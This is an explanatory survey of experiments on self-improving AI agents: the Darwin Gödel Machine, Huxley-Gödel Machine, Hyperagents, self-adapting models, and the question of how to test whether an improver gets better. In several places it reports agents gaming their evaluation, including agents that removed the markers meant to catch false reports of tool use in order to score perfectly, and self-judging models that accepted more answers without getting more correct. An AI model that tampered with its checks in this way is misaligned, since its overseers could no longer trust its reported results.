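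In general, if the possible rules depend on *r* independent digits, the agent needs at most *r* answers, and no method can guarantee success with fewer. An agent that rewrites how it chooses questions can avoid wasted ones, but the same limit applies to it. The result assumes the agent knows the general form of the rule in advance. Lu also proves that no program can always tell from the code of an arbitrary set of rules when it has asked enough questions.

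In an experiment with 12 digits, Lu measured the share of cases an agent could already answer with certainty while it was still learning. After different numbers became common, an agent that revised its list of questions averaged 50%, and one with a fixed list averaged 9%. But a simple method that never revised itself, and just picked the most informative question each time, reached 53% with about a thirteenth as many basic operations. All three needed 12 answers. The task is artificial, but the result is a reason to compare self-revision with a good ordinary method as well as with no change.

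### Would self-improving programs all end up alike?

Yampolskiy argues that self-improving programs would converge on the same program, whatever code they started from. If intelligence has an upper limit, different programs will reach it by different routes. They will then shorten their code to run faster, until they arrive at the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to be a practical relative of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which makes ideal decisions but needs unlimited computation. He presents the argument under the heading of a theorem but calls it an intuition. He also allows that the programs may not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several programs are equally short, or if the programs suit different environments.

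The argument has problems even without these exceptions. Even if a limit exists, a program may not reach it, because it may get stuck at a design that any small change would make worse. Shorter programs are also often slower. A chess program that considers every possible line of play can be very short, but it would never finish its first move. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI has the same weakness, because before each action it may have to run every candidate program up to a chosen length. Schmidhuber gives the number as up to 2^*l* for programs of *l* bits, which is more than 10^30 when *l* is 100.

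A program also couldn't generally tell that it had become as short as possible. No procedure can find the shortest program for every output, because some shorter candidates run forever and no general method can tell whether a given candidate will finish. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that certain artificial problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves one of them can be replaced by a much faster one.

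A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. Programs that do the same job on the same kind of computer may well adopt the same methods, just as programmers everywhere use sorting methods that need about *n* log *n* comparisons. But convergence on good solutions to particular problems is no reason to expect a single design for all problems.

### What a program could improve on its own

The Gödel machine shows that complete self-redesign involves no contradiction. A program can contain a full description of itself and replace every part of itself for a valid reason. It can do this without a perfect general scorer or a proof that all its own proofs are true.

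How far a self-rewriting program could improve without outside help depends on the task. On a sealed computer, it could keep improving at chess for a long time, because the rules determine who has won and it can play as many games as computing time allows. The same program could rewrite a payroll system for a year without discovering that the government had changed a tax rate. If it tried to write better essays, it would have no reliable way to tell which drafts readers preferred, and a poor method of scoring drafts could make its essays steadily worse. Even for chess, these proofs don't establish how much computation each further gain would require, the kind of quantity economic growth models try to estimate.

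## Experiments with agents that edit their own code

Programming tasks can indicate whether a self-editing program's changes are improvements, without requiring a proof. An agent tries to fix a bug, and a computer runs tests to see whether the fix works. The agent's scaffold is also software, so researchers have let agents edit their own scaffolds and have favoured the versions that go on to fix more bugs. Tests are weaker evidence than the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires, but people can test many changes that nobody could prove to be good.

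The experiments in this section change only the scaffold, so an agent can improve only by making better use of a model that somebody else trained. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the base model, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### The first self-editing programs

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called a seed improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers ran it on its own code. They scored each new improver by how much it improved other programs, then used it for the next round. Whether the improvers got better depended on the language model. The average score rose over several rounds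 with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, tried the same idea with an agent that does ordinary programming. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and requests from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests determine whether its changes solve it. (The benchmark has flaws of its own, which the next section covers.)

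The agent began with tools for opening and overwriting files and running commands. In each round, the researchers tested the current version and stored the results. The best version so far then looked through the stored results, thought of an improvement, and edited its own code to produce the next version. "Best" meant the highest value of this formula:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

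The formula counts any cost above $10 as $10 and halves an agent's total if it runs out of time on a problem. Speed and low cost affect the score so much that a correct solution using nearly all the money and time would earn about 0.5, the same as giving up immediately.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. It reached 47% in round 9, then dropped to 27% in round 13 before peaking in round 14. With so few tasks, chance can move the score by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The agent had written itself tools for changing part of a file and one for finding where a piece of code was defined.

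Some of the gain came from the rules of the experiment. Robeyns and colleagues write that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing, which SWE-bench scores don't normally reward as much. They also found that early ideas shaped later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as an elaborate way of remembering open files, its later ideas tended to be variations on that one.

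The agent gained little on hard mathematics and science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the models it could call, scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions when used alone, while the whole agent initially averaged 76%. In many runs the agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted a model that had already learned to reason.

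### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

An agent that always edits the best version so far can get stuck, because the next good design may descend from a version that looks mediocre. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dealt with this by keeping an archive of every version that still works. Any of them can become the parent of a new version, as long as it has not reached a perfect score. The system starts with one agent and repeats these steps:

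1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. **Read a failure.** OpenAI's o1 model receives the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution, and the official tests with their results.
3. **Propose a change.** o1 picks one general improvement and describes it in the form of a request to a programmer.
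4. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
5. **Check the child.** The child tries ten tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
6. **Test it in stages.** A working child tries 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140.
7. **Store it.** The child joins the archive even if it scored worse than its parent.

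The stages save money, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The Darwin Gödel Machine's other benchmark, Polyglot, has the agent solve programming exercises in six languages. Those tests used only the first two stages and cost much less.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the agent's score as a fraction and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. For an agent that scores 50% and has four such children, *w* is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. For an agent that scores 40% and has none, *w* is about 0.27. The system is therefore nearly three times as likely to choose the weaker agent, because it has explored fewer of that agent's possible descendants.

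Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet both editing the agents and solving the tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only 41 of the 80 children could still edit code. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first. A leading human-designed agent using the same base model solved 51% of the same tasks. However, all 200 tasks came from three Python projects, and most came from the web framework Django.

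On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. This gain was smaller, as one would expect when a search picks the agent that did best on a small set of tasks.

### From a failed task to a new tool

The first agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, so a one-line repair to a long file risked introducing errors in the rest of it. An analysis by o1 of a failed attempt included this risk as a reason for finer editing, along with a proposal for a tool that could change only a few lines or words.

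The resulting child, agent 6, had an elaborate new editing tool. It could insert, delete or replace numbered lines, or replace every occurrence of a piece of text, and it rejected edits that altered too much of the file. On a different branch of the archive, agent 24 acquired a simpler editing tool. The agent supplied the exact text to remove and the text to replace it with. The tool made the change only if the old text appeared exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it reported an error and changed nothing. The agent that added this tool also wrote tests for it, including one that checked that it would refuse to replace a line that appeared three times in a file.

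Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show that the same idea can perform very differently depending on how an agent implements it. Many later agents, including the best one, descended from agent 24. Other changes in the best agent's ancestry made it check that its solution altered more than the project's tests, retry if it did not, and choose among several attempts.

An improved editing tool is a clear example of a change that could make later changes easier. An agent uses the same tool to repair Django and to edit its own scaffold, so a tool that does less accidental damage should help with both.

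### What the controls show

The first agent might have found the same tools if it had gone on doing all the editing. Zhang and colleagues tested this and two other possibilities by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
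| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the agent making the edits to improve. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that later agents had become better at editing code. The number of child agents that could still edit code also suggests this: 41 of 80 in the full system and 26 of 80 when the first agent made all the edits.

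This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the 10-point difference on Polyglot is only five tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score seems fairly stable, but they report no repeats of the controls. Second, both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Spending more on it might have narrowed the gap, although its progress had slowed early in the run.

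Removing the archive of earlier versions did much more harm than preventing the improver from changing. Without an archive, a bad edit damages the agent that must make the next edit, and the system can't go back to an earlier version. The self-editing agent without an archive made no net gain on Polyglot, and on SWE-bench it scored 16 points lower than a system with an archive and a fixed improver.

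Always editing the best version, which is close to the method of Robeyns and colleagues, also lowered the SWE-bench score by about 10 points. The best agent's ancestry helps explain why. Its ancestors from iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, so a system that edited only the highest-scoring version would have abandoned the branch.

### Whether the improvements transfer

The researchers also moved the finished agents to new settings to test whether the edits had only adapted them to one model or set of tasks. They replaced the SWE-bench agent's base model without changing the scaffold. With o3-mini, the first scaffold scored 23.0% and the evolved one 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 19.0% and 59.5%. A newer model did no better than the old one in the first scaffold, but much better in the evolved one.

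The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly to other models. It raised the score from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of general improvement, but each gain is only about three tasks out of 225.

Each evolved agent also outperformed the first agent on the other's benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the first agent's score and almost as good as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The SWE-bench agent may have gained more because SWE-bench tasks require changes to large existing projects, where general tools for reading and editing code are useful, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file.

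The researchers evolved an agent using only Python tasks, then tested it on languages such as C++ and Rust. It did about as well as an agent evolved on all the languages, and much better than the original agent.

The transfer tests also help check for cheating. Because o1 saw the official tests, it could have passed on answers for an agent to store in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this, and stored answers would not have helped on another benchmark. However, the transfer tests measure only how well the agents solve tasks, not whether a transferred agent would be better at editing itself.

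### Sharing experience between agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents on separate branches can't learn from one another. If one branch develops a good search tool and another a good editing tool, each must invent the other's tool itself to have both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents pool what they have learned. The system picks two parents at a time, preferring agents that score well and solve different tasks from the others. Each parent then edits its own code using both parents' code changes, a failed task from each, and the logs and results.

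Weng and colleagues compared the pooled system with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each system produced 60 new agents on SWE-bench at a cost of about $13,000. The pooled system's best agent scored 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best. Of nine useful tools the researchers identified, the pooled system's best agent had eight and the Darwin Gödel Machine's had five. The Darwin Gödel Machine had also discovered the other four, but on branches that didn't lead to its best agent.

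The size of the SWE-bench advantage is doubtful because the two agents may have faced different sets of tasks. With the test sizes that the researchers describe, 71.0% can only be 355 of 500 tasks, and 56.7% can only be 34 of 60. The Polyglot scores, 88.3% and 68.3%, are a better comparison because both fit a set of 60 tasks, a difference of 12 tasks.

Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so neither system's full improvement came from self-editing alone. The switch helps explain how the pooled system climbed from 20% to 71% on SWE-bench, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two systems, because both switched at the same stage.

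Weng and colleagues also put bugs into agents' scaffolds and counted the rounds needed to repair them. Across five trials, pooling cut the average from 5 rounds to 1.4. But the pooled system had an easier task, because it paired each broken agent with a working relative and gave it that relative's records.

### Comparing failures

An agent that learns from a single failure can draw the wrong lesson, because the cause might be a poor search tool, a bad instruction or a quirk of that task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of comparison in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. In one, an agent looks for a pattern shared by its own attempts at two different tasks. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. It then tries to work out what the other agent did better and adapt its own scaffold, without copying the other agent's code.

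Comparing failed tasks might help an agent by narrowing its search for the fault. If a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold and one is faulty, an agent that picks a part at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only four of those parts, picking from those four raises the chance to 25%. Liu and colleagues prove that this advantage holds more generally, assuming the comparison is sound. If the two failures had different causes, the shared parts might all be working, and the agent would search in the wrong place.

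Their experiments used the Huxley-Gödel Machine for comparison, a system that chooses which agents to edit by how well their descendants have done. Both systems used the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 task attempts and 24 edits. Here are the results beside those of Weng and colleagues:

| System and its comparison | Budget for each system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
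| Group-Evolving Agents and a Darwin Gödel Machine | Equal numbers of new agents | 71.0% and 56.7% | 88.3% and 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine and a Huxley-Gödel Machine | 200 task attempts, 24 edits | 78.3% and 73.3% | 93.2% and 77.9% |

Scores in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the base models and starting agents differ. The Mendel Gödel Machine's first agent scored 68.3% on SWE-bench, higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. The same caution applies to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which lists scores for several of these systems together.

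The Mendel Gödel Machine won by three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, which could easily be chance, and by about nine tasks on Polyglot. Its Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% when Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between tasks, and to 74.6% when they instead removed the comparison between branches. Both figures are close to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, so either comparison alone brought little or no benefit. That is surprising if each one makes faults easier to find. It may partly reflect luck, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

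The agents evolved on Polyglot also differed when tested on harder tasks. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger projects, the initial agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 26.7%. On SWE-bench tasks in several languages, they scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, in the same order. An agent can thus improve greatly on the benchmark that guided its edits but gain almost nothing on related tasks, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent did.

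### What the agents could not change

The agents in these experiments had far more freedom than an indexer that tunes a few settings. They could change their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the base model's weights. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite its model's training script, but they left this out because training is expensive and would complicate the experiment. Their system also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive. A later system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

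The agents didn't always propose their own changes. The agent built by Robeyns and colleagues drew its own ideas from the stored results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed the failures and chose the improvements, and the agent only carried them out. This step never improved, even in the version that Zhang and colleagues call self-improving. They say that an agent could take over the diagnosis, and that they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

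The Darwin Gödel Machine and the 2026 systems used human-written benchmarks to evaluate changes. Robeyns and colleagues did too, but they also scored their agent on two tests, one of editing files and one of finding definitions. The agent had put these tests together at their prompting, and they were part of its own code. Letting an agent edit its own scorer is risky. In a side experiment described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, some agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to catch false reports of tool use.

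It is harder to establish whether earlier changes made later ones easier. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, claims that an agent that scores better on coding tasks has also become better at improving itself, because editing a scaffold is a coding task too. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call this a key assumption. Their control experiment gives it some support, because the system did worse when a fixed improver did the editing instead of the system's better coders.

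But an agent can improve at the benchmark without improving at editing itself. One change in the pooled system of Weng and colleagues, labelled "docutils_debug", added 10 points to an agent's score. The documentation program Sphinx depends on the Docutils library, and half of the 50 tasks that Zhang and colleagues list for the equivalent stage of testing come from Sphinx. If the label is accurate, the change helps an agent repair Sphinx but doesn't make it better at redesigning its own scaffold.

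## Experiments on whether the improving itself gets better

A self-editing agent's score can rise for ten rounds in a row even if its improver gets no better, because the improver may keep finding things to fix. The scores alone can't show whether the improver is getting better, since each version of it works on a different version of the agent.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe two programs, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, adds 0.1 to A's expected score and 0.8 to B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one appears to be eight times as good, although there is no difference between them. A better improver can also appear worse if it works late in a run, when the agent already solves nearly every task and has little left to gain.

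Some of the rise may also be luck. Chen and colleagues work out what happens when a system tries many changes, none of which helps, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. If luck is independent from one test to the next, the system will on average adopt about 4 of 99 useless changes, and its best score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. For an agent that solves half of a 60-task benchmark, a standard deviation is about 6.5 points, which gives an apparent rise of about 16 points. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions of an agent share most of their code and face the same tasks. Testing the final agent on new tasks removes the effect, but it still doesn't measure how good the agent's improver is.

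### The equal-budget test

The way to test an improver is the one suggested earlier for the indexer that rewrites its tuner:

1. Save the improver from the start of a run and another from later on.
2. Give both the same new starting program.
3. Allow both the same budget of model calls, tests and computing time.
4. Test the programs they produce on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes.
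5. Repeat the whole comparison, in case either improver was lucky.

If programs gain more from the later improver than from the earlier one, the later improver is better at improving that kind of program. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets much the same requirement, and adds that the system must then use the revised improver.

In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), as Chen and colleagues describe it, the original improver worked on one copy of a system and an updated improver worked on another. With equal budgets and sealed test data, the original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, or 47% more. This is direct evidence that the updated improver was better. To show that such gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test with improvers from several stages of a run and find that the advantage keeps growing.

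Few researchers have run even the single test. Chen and colleagues searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement in their title or abstract, and found 90 that use the term for a system they had built and tested. Of these, 26 claim a better improver. This is how they support the claim:

| What the study compares | Studies | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late improvers, same start, equal budget | 4 | Whether the improver got better |
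| Early and late improvers, same start, budget not stated as equal | 3 | The same, unless one had more resources |
| A run with a changing improver and a run with a fixed one | 7 | Whether it pays to let the improver change |
| Something else, such as a rival method | 9 | Mostly how good the whole system is |
| Nothing | 3 | Nothing about the improver |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's control, in which the first agent did all the editing, belongs in the third row. The comparison is useful, but the two improvers were working on different agents halfway through, so it has the same problem as programs A and B.

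The proposed system did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons. The exception was STOP, which had mixed results and was one of the four that ran the full test. Researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison that their system lost, although AIDE² did report that its comparison of improvers was inconclusive.

The counts may contain mistakes. An AI assistant did much of the first classification, and a third reader who examined 177 disagreements between it and a human coder found the human right in 174. But another person independently classified all the comparisons in the table. Chen and colleagues also looked at 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most of which their search had missed. Eight claim a better improver, but only STOP compared an early improver with a late one from the same starting point.

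### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that better coding agents are also better at redesigning themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025, found that this is often untrue. An agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do.

They therefore judged agents by their lineages, borrowing from Huxley the biological concept of a clade, which is an ancestor together with everything descended from it. Their measure, clade metaproductivity, combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants. Suppose one agent solves 60% of its tasks and its three children solve 50%, 45% and 40%, while another agent solves 45% and its children solve 55%, 60% and 65%. A system that compared the agents' own scores would edit the first agent again, but one that averaged the children's scores would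 choose the second, by 60% to 45%.

Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could choose its edits as a Gödel machine would. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants it has already tested. This is hardest for a new agent with few or no descendants.

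The estimates were still good enough to help. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the system produced better agents than earlier self-editing methods did, using less processor time. Wang and colleagues also took an agent that had evolved using the small model GPT-5 mini and ran it with the full GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, where it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents. As The Decoder points out, the system redesigns the agent's structure and control logic but does not change the language model.

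Successful descendants are better evidence that an agent is a good improver than a high score is, but a poor improver can have them too. If an agent has one serious fault that is easy to repair, its children will succeed no matter which program makes the repair, as happened with program B. The gains also do not always carry over to other tasks, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared this system with their own.

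### Letting agents edit the improver

An agent whose task is writing poetry rather than code could get much better at it without getting any better at changing its own program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this dependence on coding by making the improver editable too.

A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. One does the task. The other, the meta agent, reads the program's code and earlier results and may change anything in the program, including its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determined what an agent should work on next, whereas a meta agent decides this and can rewrite how it decides. The main experiments kept the base model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents fixed.

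Zhang and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same improvement as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. In paper review, the agent read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the robotics task, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that tell a learning robot how well it is doing. The agents practised by making a simulated four-legged robot walk, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. These are the median test scores from five runs:

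| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Most of the rise in paper review scores from 0 to 0.71 could come from learning the required answer format. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't use that format, and random guesses that did would score about 0.50. Learning the format is still an improvement, and the fixed improver usually failed to make it, but it is little evidence of skill in reviewing papers. In robotics, the fixed improver achieved about half of the full system's gain. Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either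 task, though hyperagents needed no such adaptation.

### Whether a learned improver works on a new subject

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a meta agent that had developed on paper review and robotics could help with grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task none of the agents had worked on. Each meta agent could create up to 50 new agents but could not change itself, so any improvement had to come from the way it already worked. The researchers measured how far the best new agent's score exceeded the starting agent's.

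The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, and agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine runs also gained little. But meta agents from the hyperagent runs made large gains. They had acquired methods useful on any subject, such as keeping a lasting memory of what they had tried and tracking each version's performance.

Chen and colleagues don't count this as an equal-budget test from the same starting point, because the researchers transferred the whole hyperagent, including the part that does the task. The transferred agent might therefore have started with better code for answering questions. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports an experiment that separates the parts, and attributes nearly all of the benefit to the meta agent. If that result holds up, the procedure for making improvements had improved, and it worked in subjects other than those it was developed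 on.

The original meta agent, however, was easy to beat. The initial grading agent scored zero because of its answer format, so the transferred improvers may have won partly by overcoming that formatting problem. A harder test would compare them with an improver written by a good programmer. Zhang and colleagues also report that gains from one run could build on those from another, but say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

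Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, used one unchanging model to play text-based games through a scaffold, rewrite that scaffold between rounds, and revise the strategy for rewriting it. The code that revised the strategy stayed fixed. On four games of moderate difficulty, the final scaffold made between 15 and 39 percentage points more progress than the first one. On NetHack, a very difficult exploration game, it made no difference. Zhou gives two limits that fit these results. The scaffold can't make up for abilities that the model lacks, and the improver needs feedback that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones.

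These gains are measured against the initial scaffold, so they don't separate the benefit of revising the strategy from the benefit of many rounds of ordinary editing. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, one agent edits both itself and a second agent that designs optimisation methods. The system beat a rival that processed the same amount of text, which is evidence of a good design but doesn't isolate the effect of the self-editing either. Zhou also cites research in which automatic scaffold redesign did not beat the simpler approach of using more computing on each task with the scaffold unchanged.

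### Training the base model

Some systems change the model's weights to get past the limits of a fixed model. According to Ren and colleagues, the model can learn from examples it has written, from its own judgements of its answers, or from trying things out in a real or simulated environment. The gains can carry over to many tasks.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues described one method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). It gives a model a short passage to learn and works as follows:

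1. The model writes notes on the passage, such as facts that follow from it.
2. A training program adjusts the model's weights using the notes.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the model to write more notes of the kind that led to good answers.

A small model scored 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 39.7% after training on its own notes as well. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it scored 47.0%. With notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it scored 46.3%.

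The last step makes the process recursive in a limited sense, because the model gets better at producing its own updates. The comparison between 39.7% and 47.0% is close to an equal-budget test, although the extra training also changed the model that learned from the notes. People supplied the passages, questions and correct answers. When the model learned one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones, which is a serious problem for a system meant to improve over many rounds.

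Ishibashi and colleagues ran another test of this kind, which Chen and colleagues include in their survey. They took the improvers from three successive rounds and applied each to the same original model. Their results favoured their method, but they did not state that the budgets were equal.

Experiments on larger models have been short. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that A-Evolve-Training (2026) ran for four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model and achieved a modest gain. That is a more realistic size than the small models many experiments use. But four rounds are too few to reveal a trend, and an improver that stayed the same could have produced the model's modest gain.

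### Five levels of control

On 10 September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which divides recursive self-improvement into five levels. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises them:

1. The AI carries out upgrades that people have designed.
2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
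4. It decides how to adapt after people have begun using it.
5. It redesigns the process of improvement.

The researchers classified 491 papers and placed about 370 (75.4%) at the first two levels and about 29 (5.9%) at Level 5. Even at Level 5, people may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release.

The levels describe how much of the process an AI controls, not how well it uses that control, so a program could reach Level 5 by rewriting its improver badly. This helps explain how 29 papers can be at the top level even though *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead offers a scale based on evidence, and its top level requires the revised improver to do better than the old one in a controlled comparison.

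Some researchers are already this cautious about their own systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots that acquire reusable skills, claims only the first three of the five levels. It counts a gain as self-improvement only if the gain is measured against a separate line of robots kept for comparison.

### Bentley's objection

In a 2018 chapter for a European Parliament study, the computer scientist Peter Bentley rejected the idea that a self-modifying AI would make itself superintelligent. He argued that intelligence develops only in response to challenges, so being free to change its own code would not be enough to make an AI more intelligent. It would also need a steady supply of harder and more varied problems, and some reward for solving them.

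The experiments support much of this. People supplied the tasks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the hyperagents. Zhou's system was completely free to rewrite its scaffold for NetHack but made no progress, because the game was too hard for the model and gave the improver too little to learn from.

But self-modification can still help once there are problems to solve. Hyperagents with a changing improver did much better than those with a fixed one on the same problems. Their improvers also helped with mathematics grading after developing on other subjects, so an AI may not need a new set of challenges for every ability. In some fields, a program can create its own challenges, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, so that its opponent improved whenever it did.

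Yang, an AI researcher, said in Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results. The hyperagents are an exception to the first point, since their meta agents choose what to edit. The second is harder to answer, because the most convincing gains come from experiments in which the system could not alter the final test.

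### Higher scores without better work

Agents have repeatedly raised their scores without doing the task better. An agent may find a gap in the tests, learn what a particular judge rewards, or interfere with the measurement. This requires no intent to cheat, because a system that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep a change that exploits a fault in the scorer.

Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged its own answers during training. It accepted more and more of them, but a hidden check showed no increase in correct answers. Other families of models accepted the same wrong answers. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was supposed to learn.

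A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues express this with a number, *λ*, for how much of the first judge's bias the second one shares. If the agent learns to exploit that bias, the second judge overstates the true gain by

*λ* × (increase in the first judge's bias)

Suppose the first judge is biased towards long answers, and an agent gains 6 points just by writing more. If the second judge has half that bias, *λ* is 0.5 and the score it gives is 3 points too high. New test questions don't solve this, because the same bias applies to them, but a program that checks the answers directly might.

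The danger is greater if the system can change its scorer. Of the 90 systems that Chen and colleagues examined, 14 could do so, and 8 of those had no fixed outside standard for approving the changes. A rising score may then reflect only more lenient scoring. EURISKO's rule with a usefulness score of 999 was an early case.

Benchmarks that nobody has tampered with can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the main test in many of these experiments, has 500 problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

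These faults affect some comparisons more than others. An experiment that changes only the scaffold uses the same model before and after, so prior exposure to the problems alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gain. But when a newer model beats an older one, it may have seen more of the answers in training. Faulty tests can also cause a self-editing system to discard a good change, because a correct repair may fail them.

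### New scaffolds and new models

SWE-bench Verified allows a rough comparison between redesigning a scaffold and waiting for a better model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, the scaffold apparently mattered far more. The evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 30 percentage points, to 50%, while switching to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original scaffold did not raise the score.

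But the original scaffold was very basic. Anthropic had reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 with a fairly simple scaffold written by people, so the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched what human programmers had already achieved with the same model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 32 points above its 2024 result. Most of that gain came from better models, although Anthropic's scaffold may also have improved and the newer model may have already seen some of the problems.

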